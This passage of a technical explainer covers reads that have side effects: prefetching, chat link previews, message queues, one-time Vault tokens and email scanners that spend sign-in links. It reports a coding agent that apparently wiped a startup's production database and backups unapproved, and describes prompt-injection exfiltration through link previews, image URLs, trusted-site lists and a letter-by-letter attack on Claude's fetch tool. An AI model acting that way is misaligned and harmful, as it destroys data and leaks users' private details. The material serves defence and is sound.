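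Even the "conservative" setting sometimes prefetches pages that users don't open. In Cloudflare's test on its own documentation pages, users did not go on to open 6% of the prefetched pages. The "moderate" setting prefetches earlier and wastes more requests. The online shop platform Shopify found that it produced nearly four times as many early requests on desktop as "conservative", and about 14% more page requests overall. *Speculative Loading* (westonruter), a WordPress developer's proposal to make "moderate" the default on some sites, quotes these figures. As of autumn 2026, WordPress had kept "conservative" as the default but let hosting companies change it.

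Some web frameworks prefetch links automatically. Next.js first prefetches links visible on the screen, then those the user hovers over or touches. Turbo's *Attributes and Meta Tags* describes a setting that turns off prefetching on hover, so a developer who adds Turbo to an old site with links that delete data through GET requests has to know the setting exists.

### AI crawlers and browser agents

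Cases of AI crawlers or browser agents deleting something just by following a link do not appear to be well documented for 2025 and 2026. Such cases could easily go unnoticed. When an agent operates the user's own browser, its requests carry the user's cookies and the browser's usual name, so a deletion would look like the user's own click in the server's log.

In a different kind of incident, a widely reported deletion in April 2026, the founder of PocketOS, a startup, said that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds. By the founder's account in ITPro, the agent ran into a credential problem during a routine task, then used an access token to send the hosting provider a command that deleted the data. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, likewise reports that the agent chose to "fix" the problem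 by wiping the data, without human approval. A host that asks for approval before destructive commands could have caught that call, provided it recognised the command as destructive.

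## Link previews in messaging apps and AI chat clients

When someone pastes a link to a news article into a chat, most messaging apps show a small card with the page's title, a few lines of text and a picture. Developers call this unfurling. To make the card, a program has to request the page before anyone clicks the link, much as a prefetcher does. The requested address can carry private information to whoever runs the site, a danger that played little part in the prefetching trouble of 2005. If an AI agent writes the message, an attacker may be able to influence what information the address carries.

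### How an app makes the card

Suppose a member of staff posts the link to report 17 in Slack, a chat service for workplaces. Slack's server finds the address in the message, sends a GET request and searches the reply for metadata, which site owners include for this purpose:

```
<meta property="og:title" content="Report 17: Sales in the north">
<meta property="og:image" content="https://docs.example.com/covers/17.png">
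```

According to Slack's description of its robots, its preview program requests as little of the page as it can, then fetches the preview's picture. Slack reuses the reply across its whole service for about 30 minutes. The program ignores robots.txt, the file in which site owners ask crawlers to stay away from certain pages. Slack says this is because the program doesn't follow links and acts on behalf of a person. A robots.txt rule that keeps Googlebot away from a delete link therefore wouldn't stop Slack's program from requesting it.

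A messaging app may request a link even when it shows no preview card. According to Slack's *Unfurling links in messages*, the company's servers must fetch every address in a message to find out what kind of content it leads to. Users can turn previews off, as Slack's *Share links and set preview preferences* explains, but that setting is for people who don't want to see them. It doesn't let the person who posts a link stop Slack's server from requesting it.

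A preview can begin before the message is sent. If the company that runs the document server has connected its own app to Slack, Slack can notify that app as soon as someone pastes one of the company's links into the message box. The notice contains the address and the user's identifier, so the company can learn that this person was about to share report 17 even if they delete the draft. The app can also check that the person who posted the link has access and then show private content on the card. Everyone in the channel sees the card, including people who can't open the report themselves.

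### Who requests the page

The request can come from the sender's device, the recipient's device or a server belonging to the app's maker. Mysk's *Link Previews* (2020), a study by two researchers working in their spare time, compared popular chat apps on iOS and Android:

| Who requests the page | Apps that did this in 2020 | What the linked site learns | What the app's maker learns from the preview |
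|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Threema, TikTok, WeChat, Signal with previews off | Nothing until someone taps the link | Nothing |
| The sender's device | iMessage, Viber, WhatsApp, Signal with previews on | The sender's IP address | Nothing, if the messages are encrypted end to end |
| The recipient's device | Two apps that Mysk did not name | The recipient's IP address | Nothing, if the device contacts the site directly |
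| The app's server | Discord, Facebook Messenger, Google Hangouts, Instagram, LINE, LinkedIn, Slack, Twitter, Zoom | That somebody has shared the link | The link and some or all of the page |

An IP address identifies an internet connection and can reveal roughly where somebody is. When the recipient's app generates the preview, a stranger can get the recipient's IP address by sending a link to a site the stranger controls. The recipient only has to look at the message. Mysk considered this design unsafe, and reported that one of the two apps had fixed the problem and the other was working on it. When the sender's app generates the preview, the site gets the sender's address instead, but the sender has at least chosen to share the link.

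Leaving the request to the app's server hides both people's IP addresses, but it gives a copy of the page to a company they may not have meant to share it with. This matters most for private links, such as a shared Dropbox file that anyone with the link can open. In 2020, Discord's server downloaded up to 15 MB of a linked file and Slack's up to 50 MB, enough for most documents. Instagram's servers had no limit. When Mysk sent a link to a 2.6 GB file in one message, several of them downloaded it at once, transferring about 24.7 GB in total. Facebook, which owned Instagram, replied that this was working as intended. Such downloads seem to conflict with the HTTP standard's condition that reasonable use of a safe method places no unusual burden on the server.

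LINE encrypted its messages end to end, so only the sender and recipient could read them, but the app then sent any links in them to LINE's own server to make previews. That server also passed both users' IP addresses to the linked site. LINE stopped passing on the addresses but continued to defend using its server for previews.

Mysk also found that the preview servers of Instagram and LinkedIn ran the JavaScript in linked pages for at least 20 seconds. A site that records a page as read only after a script runs, as webmail does with messages, would count such a server as a reader.

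Individual apps have probably changed since 2020. For example, Facebook had switched off previews in Messenger and Instagram for European users by February 2021 because of European rules. But an app that shows previews still has to use one or more of these designs, and the choice determines who learns what.

### Previews that trigger an action

A preview server doesn't have the user's login cookie, but it can still trigger links that work without a login, such as one-time links and approval links.

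n8n, a program for automating workflows, can pause a workflow, send someone a message with links to approve or decline the next step, and continue when it gets an answer. michael-radency (2025), in *Do not trigger sendAndWait response on bot visit*, changed the program so that a bot's visit to an approval link no longer counts as an answer. The related ticket concerns Google Chat, so the visitor was probably the program that makes its link previews. Before the change, a workflow could apparently have received an answer before anybody had read the question.

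The fix works only for bots that n8n recognises, and anyone who has an approval link can still use it. n8n's *Approvals* notes that a signature prevents people from altering the link, but that n8n can't tell who clicked it. The first decision is final, so clicking the other link can't correct a mistake. n8n is introducing an alternative for Slack in which the approver presses a button inside the message. Slack signs the notice of the click, and n8n checks the signature and whether that person is on the list of approvers, so fetching an address is no longer enough to approve anything. The fix for delete links also replaces a link with a button.

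### How an address carries data

A server needs to know which page to return, so it receives the page's address, including any search terms. Suppose an agent looks up a customer on an outside search site:

```
https://search.example/find?q=Maria+Jensen+overdue+invoice
```

The search site's operator can now learn that Maria Jensen has an overdue invoice, whatever the site sends back. Encryption hides this part of the address from others along the way, but not from the server that receives it. By the observer test, the call is not read-only for the operator of the search site, even if it is for everyone at the agent's company.

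An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, by planting instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. If the agent follows them, it writes a link to the attacker's site and puts private details from the conversation into the address. *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, a report by the security company PromptArmor, explains that a link preview exposes these details without the click that the attacker would usually have to wait for. The messaging app requests the address as soon as the agent's message arrives, and the attacker can read the details in the site's log.

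In this attack, the agent doesn't need a web tool. It only has to send a message to the person it is working for, and the messaging app makes the request. A host that reviews the agent's tool calls will therefore see only the message. If the host does see a request, a rule that allows every GET will let it through. To catch it, the host would have to treat external reads differently from reads of local data.

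### Agents in Slack and Telegram

The security researcher Johann Rehberger described the problem in Slack in 2024, in Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*. Rehberger posted a link from a small program and found a request from Slack's preview robot in the linked site's log. By default, Slack previewed links posted by apps in the same way as links posted by people, so a chatbot misled by prompt injection could leak data through them. The remedy was to add two settings to each message:

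```
"unfurl_links": false,
"unfurl_media": false
```

To turn off link previews in Slack, developers need two settings, one for pages of text and one for images, video and audio. Slack's documentation now advises developers to consider turning previews off for messages written by a language model, but Slack still previews everything by default.

Developers can easily forget these settings. Anthropic published an MCP server that let agents post to Slack but left previews on. NVD's *CVE-2025-34072 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, describes how an agent using this server could be tricked into leaking private data without anyone clicking a link. The security company VulnCheck rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, and Rehberger gave it 7.5 in Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory*. Anthropic had already retired the server, so people who still used it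 had to protect themselves. Rehberger suggested adding the same two lines to the functions that post and reply to messages.

In 2026 PromptArmor tested the problem more widely by setting up a website that recorded preview requests. It invited people to have their own agents post links to the site in various messaging apps. The site showed which preview bot had made each request and what data the URL contained. Participants could then report which agent and app they had used, including pairings that produced no request.

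PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can use through messaging apps, leaked data in this way by default when used with Telegram. Setting "linkPreview" to false in OpenClaw's Telegram configuration stopped the requests. A recorded request is good evidence that a pairing of agent and app is exposed, because it shows that the data reached the outside site. The test is much weaker evidence of how common the problem is, because volunteers chose what to test and identified their own agents. PromptArmor expects many other pairings to be affected, and wants messaging apps to let people turn off previews for an entire channel where an agent writes.

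Turning previews off for the agent's messages prevents the automatic request with little inconvenience, since the user can still open the link. It doesn't help if the user clicks a link that contains private data, or if the agent has a fetch tool and requests the address itself. The setting also has to cover every way the agent can post a message.

### Images and lists of trusted sites

AI chat clients can leak data in the same way when they display images. If a model's reply contains the address of a picture, the client may load it automatically, sending any private text in the address to the picture's server. Rehberger reported this flaw to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. In May 2023 Microsoft limited image loading in Bing Chat with a Content-Security-Policy header, which tells the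 browser where a page may load content from. OpenAI added a check to ChatGPT that December, but Rehberger later found ways around it and noticed that the macOS and iOS apps didn't have it.

A list of trusted sites can still allow leaks if any page on those sites can pass data to an attacker. Willison describes a January 2026 case involving Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant. A planted email caused the assistant to put text from dozens of other messages into the address of an image. Superhuman allowed images from docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms, and Google Forms accepts answers sent by GET. Loading the "image" therefore submitted the text to the attacker's form, so a request meant only to display a picture both leaked data and performed a write. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the problem.

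In a case from September 2025, the list of trusted sites for Salesforce's AI agent included an address that Salesforce no longer owned. Security researchers registered the address and, in a demonstration, received customers' data there. Redirects can also bypass such a list, because an approved site may forward the request to one that isn't on it, and checking only the first address won't detect this.

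In May 2026 Willison reported that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let its agent email the user's own inbox without approval. When the user opened such a message, the images in it could send data to an outside site. That data could include download links for files in OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage. The links work without a login, so an attacker who received one could fetch the file. Senders also use images, called tracking pixels, to find out whether somebody has opened an email, but these don't normally contain stolen text.

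### OpenAI's rule for automatic fetching

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) describes a stricter test, in which ChatGPT checks whether the exact address was already public rather than whether the site is trustworthy. OpenAI runs a crawler that collects addresses from the open web and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If the crawler has seen an address, the agent may fetch it automatically. Otherwise, the system either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

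OpenAI reasons that an address already on the public web is unlikely to contain a secret from somebody's chat. A newly written address with Maria Jensen's name and her overdue invoice won't be in the index, so the agent can't fetch it without warning the user, even if the site is reputable. The private link to report 17 won't be in the index either, so the user gets a warning before the agent can use it up. But the rule will also trigger warnings for legitimate pages that the crawler hasn't found, and OpenAI itself argues that frequent false alarms teach people to click through warnings without thinking.

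The rule also leaves a narrower leak. The agent can't write a new address, but it can still reveal information by choosing among existing ones. Rehberger points out that an attacker needs only 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit. An agent that has read the attacker's instructions could then spell out a word by visiting the matching pages in order. A choice among N addresses carries at most log₂ N bits, so each visit can reveal up to about 5.2 bits with 36 pages and 12 bits with 4,096.

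Rehberger suggests storing replies for a few minutes, or refusing to visit the same address twice in a session, so that an agent couldn't repeat a letter by fetching its page again. Either measure would make the attack harder, but an attacker with a large site could assign several pages to each letter. Rehberger also worries that some OpenAI developers might build a new feature without using the check, as seems to have happened with the earlier apps.

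OpenAI claims only that the rule prevents quiet leaks through the address. The rule doesn't make a page's content trustworthy, and it does little to prevent side effects. In the MythTV case, Googlebot found delete links by crawling an open server, so such a link could also appear in an index of public addresses. A crawler has seen every address in the index, but fetching one again could still do harm.

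### Claude's web fetch tool

Anthropic used a different rule for Claude's web fetch tool. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude could fetch an address only if it had already appeared in the conversation, for example in a user's message, a search result or a page fetched earlier. Because Claude could not fetch an address it had written itself, the rule blocked the simplest attack, in which the agent adds private data to the end of an address. When the tool came out, Willison (2025) noticed that the rule was weak in the many applications that give the model text from outside sources as part of the user's message, because the tool would accept addresses from that text.

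Ayush Paul found a different gap, in the permission to follow links from fetched pages, and published it on 9 July 2026. He built a website with instructions requiring Claude to identify its user by navigating the site one letter at a time, and each page offered links for the next letter (Willison, 2026). Claude followed the rule because it visited only addresses the site had supplied, but the sequence of visits spelled out details about the user from earlier conversations. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. The site showed these instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking the page would not have seen them.

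אִם יִרְצֶה הַשֵּׁם's *The Read-Only Lie*, a commentary on the attack, estimates how much information leaked. Each page had 27 links, one for each letter and one for the hyphen, so each visit carried log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. Roughly 30 visits would carry about 143 bits, enough for a name, a city and an employer. Claude inferred Paul's home city from the name of a school hackathon without being told it directly, so deleting obvious personal details from the model's memory might not have prevented the leak.

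Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it did not pay Paul a reward. It fixed the flaw by stopping the tool from following links in pages it had fetched. This closes the route completely, because the site can no longer offer a new set of letters after each visit. It also makes the tool less useful, since Claude can't move from one page of a manual to the next unless the user or a search supplies the next address.

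An attacker who could get enough pages into the search results might still use Claude's choice among them as a signal, though this would be harder than putting links on the attacker's own page. Untrusted text in a user's message could also supply a list of addresses. Developers can reduce both risks by capping the number of fetches, or by limiting the tool to named sites, provided that none of those sites can pass data on. With 27 choices per fetch, a cap of five would limit the leak to five letters, or about 24 bits. A page with more links would leak more per fetch. According to Anthropic's documentation, the tool had no cap by default.

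The same commentary proposes letting Claude follow links only on sites the user has named in the conversation. Users could then send Claude through a long manual, but an unknown site from a search could not start a chain of visits. The user would still have to judge the site correctly, and Paul's coffee-shop site would have looked harmless in a browser. Another proposal is to watch for rapid visits to one site in which each address is one character longer than the last. That pattern closely fits Paul's attack, but an attacker could avoid it by giving the pages unrelated names.

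## Reads that use up what they read

Some systems deliberately use up, hide or alter a resource when a program reads it. This pattern, consume-on-read, has two main purposes. The first is to give each job in a list to only one worker, because two workers with the same job might charge a customer twice. The second is to let a secret, such as a password or a login link, open only once, so that a copy left in a log or a mailbox is useless. The side effect is intentional, unlike that of a delete link that works by GET, which is a mistake site owners can repair. It does harm when a program reads the resource only to look at it.

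### Message queues

A message queue holds jobs that one program leaves for others. Suppose the document server queues the job "email report 17 to the board", and a separate program, the worker, collects jobs and sends the emails. In Amazon SQS, a queue service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the worker receives a message, does the work, and then deletes the message with another call. According to AWS's *Amazon SQS visibility timeout*, SQS hides a message from all other workers as soon as one receives it, for 30 seconds by default and 12 hours at most. If the worker crashes before deleting the message, the message reappears when that time is up and another worker can try.

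SQS also counts how often it has handed out each message. The queue's owner can set a limit, maxReceiveCount, after which SQS moves the message to a dead-letter queue. AWS's *Using dead-letter queues in Amazon SQS* describes this as a separate queue for messages that no worker has processed successfully. The limit stops a faulty job from circulating forever, but SQS counts an agent that only looked at a message the same way as a worker that tried to process it and failed. Viewing a message in the AWS web console also adds to the count. To keep views from sending messages to the dead-letter queue, AWS's *Troubleshoot Amazon SQS dead-letter queue and DLQ redrive issues* suggests raising the limit or not viewing messages in the console.

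Suppose the limit is three and the timeout is 30 seconds. A user asks an agent to keep an eye on the queue, and both the agent and the worker ask for a message every 40 seconds:

| Time | Who asks | Reply | Receive count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Agent | "Email report 17 to the board" | 1 |
| 0:10 | Worker | Nothing, because the message is hidden | 1 |
| 0:40 | Agent | The same job | 2 |
| 0:50 | Worker | Nothing | 2 |
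| 1:20 | Agent | The same job | 3 |
| 1:30 | Worker | Nothing | 3 |
| 2:00 | Agent | Nothing, because SQS moves the message to the dead-letter queue | Over the limit |
| 2:10 | Worker | Nothing, because the message is no longer in the queue | – |

The board never gets the report, although nothing was wrong with the job and it never reached the worker. Whoever investigates the dead-letter queue will probably look for a fault in the job or the worker. The timing in this example is unlucky, but even two looks would leave the worker with one attempt instead of three. AWS's *Why are my Amazon SQS messages unexpectedly sent to a DLQ?* gives a default limit of 10, which an agent that looks once a minute would use up in ten minutes.

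The job may also disappear sooner than its owner expects, because a message from a standard queue keeps its original date when SQS moves it to a dead-letter queue. If the message has already waited one day, a dead-letter queue that keeps messages for four days will delete it after three. In a FIFO queue, which preserves the order of messages, reading one message also holds up all later messages in its group until the first is visible again or deleted.

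An agent can reduce the harm by setting the timeout to zero after each read, which makes the message available again immediately but doesn't undo the receive. If the user only wants to know how many jobs are waiting, the agent can check the queue's ApproximateNumberOfMessagesVisible metric, which AWS publishes, without receiving any messages.

RabbitMQ, a queue program that companies can run themselves, gives clearer warnings. RabbitMQ's web interface describes getting messages from a queue as "a destructive action". In RabbitMQ's *HTTP API Reference*, the call named "get" is a POST, because it changes the state of the queue:

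```
POST /api/queues/main/reports/get
{ "count": 5, "ackmode": "ack_requeue_true", "encoding": "auto" }
```

This request fetches up to five messages and puts them back. With "ack_requeue_false", the caller gets the same messages, but RabbitMQ marks them for deletion. Programs that connect through RabbitMQ's messaging protocol can also choose automatic acknowledgement. According to RabbitMQ's *Consumer Acknowledgements and Publisher Confirms*, a message in that mode counts as delivered as soon as RabbitMQ has sent it, so a program that crashes while displaying a job can lose that job.

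Putting a message back can also bring it closer to deletion. RabbitMQ's *Quorum Queues* describes a type of queue that keeps copies on several machines. Since version 4.0, these queues have had a default limit of 20 redeliveries, after which RabbitMQ deletes the message unless the owner has set up a dead-letter destination. Returning a message with the "reject" command or losing the connection counts towards the limit. Returning it with "nack" also counted before version 4.3, but no longer does. A script that fetches a message, prints it and exits without acknowledging it therefore uses up an attempt.

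Apache Kafka largely avoids the problem. It keeps messages in a log for a set period, whether or not they have been read, and each group of consumers records its position in the log by committing an offset. An agent that reads under its own group name doesn't take messages away from the workers. If it joins the workers' group and commits offsets there, the workers may skip the jobs it has read. RabbitMQ offers similar logs, called streams, and its interface doesn't show the warning for them.

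### Secrets that can be read once

One-time secrets use the same mechanism for a different purpose. A web service for sharing passwords may delete each password after showing it, so that the link is useless to anyone who finds it later. In Vault, HashiCorp's program for storing passwords and keys, a token that has already been used also warns the recipient that someone else may have read the secret.

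Suppose a build server has to pass a database password to an application. HashiCorp's *Response wrapping* explains how it can do so without seeing the password. The build server requests the password from Vault, asks for the reply to be wrapped, and sets a lifetime, such as 15 minutes. Vault puts the reply in private storage attached to a new single-use token and returns only the token. The build server passes the token to the application, which exchanges it for the password in a step called unwrapping. The build server's logs may contain the token but not the password.

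If unwrapping fails, the token may have expired, or somebody else may already have read the password. HashiCorp advises raising an alert and checking Vault's audit logs to find out which. Misurelli demonstrates the method with Jenkins, a widely used build server, in *Vault response wrapping makes the secret zero challenge a piece of cake*. A thief might try to avoid detection by reading the password and wrapping it again in a fresh token. But Vault records the path of the request that created each token, so an application that expects a token from "secret/foo" should refuse one from any other path.

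An agent asked to check whether the token works could easily set off the alarm. According to HashiCorp's *unwrap*, the command gives the same result as an ordinary "vault read" of the secret, so the agent can't tell from the result that it has used up the token. When the application then fails to unwrap the token, staff investigate a suspected break-in. They can't simply dismiss the alert, because the password is now in the agent's session record, where other people may be able to read it.

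Vault's "lookup" operation checks a token without revealing the secret or using up the token. It returns the token's creation time, creation path and lifetime, and fails if the token is spent or expired. SQS has no equivalent for message contents, so an agent can't read a message without receiving it.

### What email scanners open, and when

Many companies use software that opens the links in incoming email to check for malware and fake login pages. Like link previews in messaging apps, these requests reach a site before the recipient has clicked anything. They are harder to recognise than previews. Slack identifies its preview robot by name, but many scanners imitate an ordinary browser so that criminals can't show them a harmless page.

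Microsoft Defender for Office 365, a security service for business email, can open links at several points. According to Microsoft's guide to its filtering stages, the service opens a link in a sandbox at delivery if earlier checks found the message or link suspicious, a process Microsoft calls detonation. The service also fetches every file that a message links to and tests it like an attachment.

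Safe Links, another part of Defender, normally rewrites the links in a message so that a click goes first to Microsoft's server, which checks the address against a list of known malicious links before sending the user on. According to Microsoft, Safe Links also scans links before delivery and, in the background, opens those without a valid reputation in an isolated environment. Under the recommended settings, Microsoft holds a message until the scan is finished.

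Many of these checks can't use up a one-time link, because comparing an address with a list doesn't send anything to the linked site, but detonation does contact the site and can use the link up. No scanner has seen a one-time link's address before, which may make detonation more likely, though Microsoft could also judge the site as a whole. Suped's *Why is Microsoft scanning links in my emails at a high rate?* (2025) gives separate addresses for each message as one reason Microsoft's requests to a site can outnumber its human readers.

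Some scanners also return to the same links after a week or a month, according to Omeda, a company that runs email for publishers. A site therefore can't protect its links just by ignoring requests in the first minute after delivery.

### Links spent before the user clicks

Many sites email users a link with a random token that signs them in, resets a password or confirms an address. If the site marks the token as used on a GET request, a scanner that opens the link uses up the token, and the user gets an error when they click it. The user will probably ask for a new link, which the scanner may use up as well.

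In *"Link protect" software breaks passwordless auth*, a thread on the forum of the login service Auth0, a developer reported that emailed sign-in links failed for a customer whose mail went through a Mimecast scanner. Auth0's staff found no workaround, since the service's emailed links work only once. Email security companies have the problem too. Mailprotector's *Users cannot sign into Console from email link* tells customers to set exceptions in other companies' scanners because those scanners make Mailprotector's own sign-in links expire.

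A scan can also happen at the moment of the click. In the forum thread *Safelinks*, a customer of a healthcare service said that Safe Links intercepted a click on a one-time password-reset link, so the page that opened said the link had expired. Oregon State's *Exchange* help page explains how to copy such a link without clicking it and paste it into a separate tool. This bypasses the protection, so the page advises users to do it only with links they know are legitimate.

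The user may see an error even though the action succeeded. Auth0 can block an account after repeated login attempts and email the owner a link to unblock it. In *Getting Authentication error "URL can be used only once"*, naresh.seth reported that the link failed in Outlook but worked in Gmail, and that the account was unblocked despite the error. A scanner probably followed the link first. If so, it removed a protection against password guessing before the owner had decided whether the login attempts were legitimate.

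*Possible major problem with MS Defender scanning/clicking links??* (Kwitny, 2023) describes a company that emailed staff links to approve or reject requests. In July 2023, requests began to be approved as soon as the emails arrived. "Approve" was the first link in each message, and when Kwitny put "Reject" first, the requests were rejected instead. Kwitny then logged the visitors' IP addresses and traced the clicks to Defender. This is good evidence because swapping the links was a small experiment and the log identified the source. Another forum member added that such a process has no authorisation, since anyone who has a link can use it.

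Automated clicks also make confirmation emails less reliable. A site sends one to check that the owner of an address wants an account. Trusona, which sells login software, points out that an attacker can register with someone else's address and let that person's email scanner confirm it. The scanner's click shows only that the message reached a mail system. *Exploring the Impact of Nonhuman Interactions on Email Send Metrics* (2020), from M3AAWG, an industry group that works against email abuse, warns that automated clicks can also subscribe people to mailing lists or unsubscribe them without their consent.

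### Scanners that send POST requests

Careful developers tried to follow the HTTP standard by having the GET load a page whose script then sent a POST to complete the login. *Shifting Cyber Norms*, by the developer of a site that monitors the Dutch parliament, reports that this no longer works. A user kept seeing a message that the login link had already been used. The server's log showed a POST from a Microsoft IP address, which got a normal reply, and then the user's POST, which failed. The scanner had loaded the page and run its JavaScript, which sent the first POST.

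The developer considers this a serious violation of the convention that programs don't send POSTs just to see what happens, but concedes that Microsoft could argue that it followed a link with a GET and the site's own page then caused the change. That argument has some merit, because a script that acts as soon as a page loads makes the original GET unsafe in practice.

### How common automated clicks are

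Automated clicks inflate the figures that newsletter companies report to advertisers, so the companies measure them. GlueLetter's *Bot clicks in 2026* classified 56% of about 105 million newsletter clicks from January to May 2026 as automated. The rate was 7.0% for Gmail addresses and 28.3% for outlook.com, but 84.8% for addresses ending in ".gov" and 92.7% for those ending in ".org". Omeda found that 87.3% of clicks across its platform were automated in the first quarter of 2026, when it processed 1.77 billion emails. In a press release carried by The Green Sheet, the email analytics company Omnivery put the share at 80 to 95% for organisations protected by major security products and 16.6% for ordinary consumers.

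These companies sell ways to filter such clicks, and each uses its own rules to decide which are automated. One of Omeda's rules removes any click within five seconds of sending, although a few people do click that fast. The companies agree that the rate of automated clicks is far higher for workplace addresses than for personal ones. M3AAWG found the same pattern in 2020, with an effect of under 10% for senders who mostly write to consumers and 20 to 80% for those who write to businesses.

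Scanners can account for most of the clicks on a newsletter while opening links in only a small share of the emails. Suppose a newsletter with ten links goes to 100 people. A scanner opens every link in ten of the emails, which makes 100 clicks, and 15 readers click one link each. About 87% of the clicks are automated, though the scanner opened links in only a tenth of the emails. None of these figures measures how often scanners use up sign-in or password-reset links. But the rates by domain suggest that a site with many government or business users will have the problem much more often than one whose users have Gmail.

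Scanning behaviour can also change suddenly. ClickDimensions' *Statement About Increase in Non-Human Interactions Since June 2023* reports that many Office 365 mailboxes began registering clicks on almost every link that month, though this affected a very small proportion of senders. Kwitny's approval links, which had been working, failed a few weeks later.

The same clicks distort tests in which companies send fake phishing emails to see who falls for them. *What You See is Not What You Get* (2023), which compared three versions of such an email, notes that mail systems can record opens and clicks that no user made. The researchers expected users affected by security measures to be spread evenly across the three groups, so the comparison should still hold. That even spread doesn't help a manager who reads the raw list of clicks and may blame an employee for one a scanner made.

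### Remedies and their costs

The usual remedy is a landing page with a button. The GET shows the page and leaves the token unused, and the server spends the token only when the user presses the button and the browser sends a POST:

```
GET  /signin?token=7be1     shows a "Sign in" button
POST /signin   token=7be1   spends the token and signs the user in
```

The user has to click once more, and the page must not contain a script that submits the form automatically. The scanner in *Shifting Cyber Norms* did not press buttons, but the developer expects that to change. An AI agent with access to a mailbox that opens a link to find out what a message is about may well press the button too, since it is designed to operate web pages.

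Sites can also send a short code, which the user types into the page where the login began. A scanner has no address to fetch, so it can't use up the code. But users have to copy the code by hand, and a criminal with a fake login page can trick them into typing it there. A short code is also easier to guess than a long token. If the code has six digits and the server enforces a limit of five attempts, a guesser has a 1 in 200,000 chance of getting it right.

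*Shifting Cyber Norms* recommends that sites accept repeated use of a link. This does little harm when the link confirms an address, because the second click can show that the address is already confirmed. It doesn't help if an impostor opened the account and a scanner confirmed it. Repeated use is riskier for a sign-in link, since anyone who finds a link that still works can log in. Having the link expire after a few minutes limits the danger, but an email held for scanning may arrive after the link has expired.

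Some login companies try to recognise scanners instead. Stytch says its product lets a scanner inspect the page without using up the token or starting a session. When this works, the user notices nothing. But M3AAWG expects scanners to become nearly impossible to tell from people, and a wrong guess either uses up the token or locks out a real user. A captcha, a puzzle meant to stop programs, annoys users, and *Shifting Cyber Norms* warns that it may lead Microsoft to treat the site as suspicious.

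The recipient's company can exempt certain messages or web addresses from scanning, but the site that sends the link has no control over this. Kwitny solved the approval problem by letting all messages from one sender bypass the anti-phishing checks, and noted that an outsider could also bypass them by forging that sender's address. Microsoft lets companies list web addresses that Safe Links won't rewrite or scan before delivery, though it may still block them when a user clicks.

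### Unsubscribing with one click

Email has a standard way to keep automated fetches from unsubscribing people. Mailing lists have long put an unsubscribe address in a header of each message so that mail programs can show their own "Unsubscribe" button. Security software fetched those addresses too, and a list that acted on the GET would remove subscribers who hadn't asked to leave. Many lists added a confirmation page, but then the mail program's button couldn't unsubscribe the reader by itself.

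RFC 8058, published in 2017, solves this by requiring a POST for one-click unsubscribing. The sender adds two headers:

```
List-Unsubscribe: <https://news.example/u/9f3b71>
List-Unsubscribe-Post: List-Unsubscribe=One-Click
```

When the user presses the button, the mail program sends a POST to the address with "List-Unsubscribe=One-Click" in the body. The standard forbids mail providers from sending this request without the user's consent. It also forbids cookies and other login details in the request, so the address itself must identify the subscriber and the list, and it should be hard to guess. A scanner that fetches the address sends only a GET, and the list's server can respond with an ordinary confirmation page.

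The list's owner has to build a handler for the POST, and the mail program has to support the headers. The standard also doesn't cover unsubscribe links in the text of a message, which still need a page with a button. Sign-in links can't use the same method, because the mail program would send the POST, leaving the user's browser logged out.

### Previews that spoil the real run

A preview that reads a one-time resource can make its own prediction false. Suppose a deployment script has a dry-run mode that unwraps a single-use Vault token to check that the password is there. The dry run reports that the deployment will work, but the real run then fails because the dry run already used the token.

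In Rushby's notation, a dry run that performs read a in state s gets output(s, a) and leaves the system in state step(s, a). The real run therefore gets output(step(s, a), a). For an ordinary lookup the two results are equal, but here the dry run gets the password and the real run gets an error. Making the dry run more realistic doesn't help, because actually performing the read uses up the token.

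The dry run could save the password and pass it to the real run, but then the saved plan would contain a secret that Vault was meant to keep out of files. If the dry run saves a job from a queue, the job becomes available to other workers when the timeout ends, so the real run and another worker may both do it. Some systems run the reads an agent is likely to make before the agent requests them. If such a system reads a job from a RabbitMQ queue with automatic acknowledgement and then discards the result, the job is lost.

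For Vault, the dry run should use the lookup operation, report that the token is unspent, and give its expiry time. Another program could still unwrap the token before the real run starts, so this result doesn't guarantee that the real run can unwrap it. If a system has no such operation, the dry run should skip the read and list the resource as unchecked.

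## Reads that tell someone they happened

A read can leave a document unchanged and still show someone that it happened, so by the observer test it isn't read-only for that person.

| Mechanism | Who learns of the read | What they learn | Can the reader prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read receipt | The sender | That the recipient opened the message, and when | Usually, by refusing or changing a setting |
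| Tracking pixel | The sender, often a tracking company too | Time, IP address, type of mail program | Usually, by blocking remote images |
| Profile-view notice | The profile's owner | The viewer's name or job | Often, with a private mode |
| Presence indicator | Others who have the document open | Who is there, sometimes where their cursor is | Seldom, except by reading a copy |
| Audit log | Administrators and security staff | Account, file and time | No |
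| File access time | Anyone who may see the file's details | The time of a recent read, but not the reader | Yes, with the right system settings |
| Canary token | Whoever planted it | That someone opened or used the decoy, and often from where | Only by recognising it first |

### Receipts, profile views and shared documents

An email read receipt starts with a request from the sender, in a header line such as:

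```
Disposition-Notification-To: owner@docs.example.com
```

When someone opens an email that requests a read receipt, their mail program may send a short notice to the address given in the request. Many programs ask the user first. Chat apps mostly send receipts without asking, so a reader who doesn't want to send one has to find the setting and turn it off beforehand.

The mailbox keeps a record of its own. IMAP, the protocol that many mail programs use to fetch messages from a server, offers the same read with and without the side effect:

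```
FETCH 17 BODY[]        returns message 17 and marks it as read
FETCH 17 BODY.PEEK[]   returns message 17 and leaves it unread
```

The sender learns nothing from either command. But a colleague who shares the mailbox may assume that somebody has dealt with a message marked as read.

LinkedIn tells members who has viewed their profile. Its private mode hides the visitor's name, but the member still learns that someone visited. Google Docs shows everyone in a document who else has it open. A signed-in reader can avoid appearing in that list by reading a downloaded copy, but the download may show up in an audit log.

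### Tracking pixels

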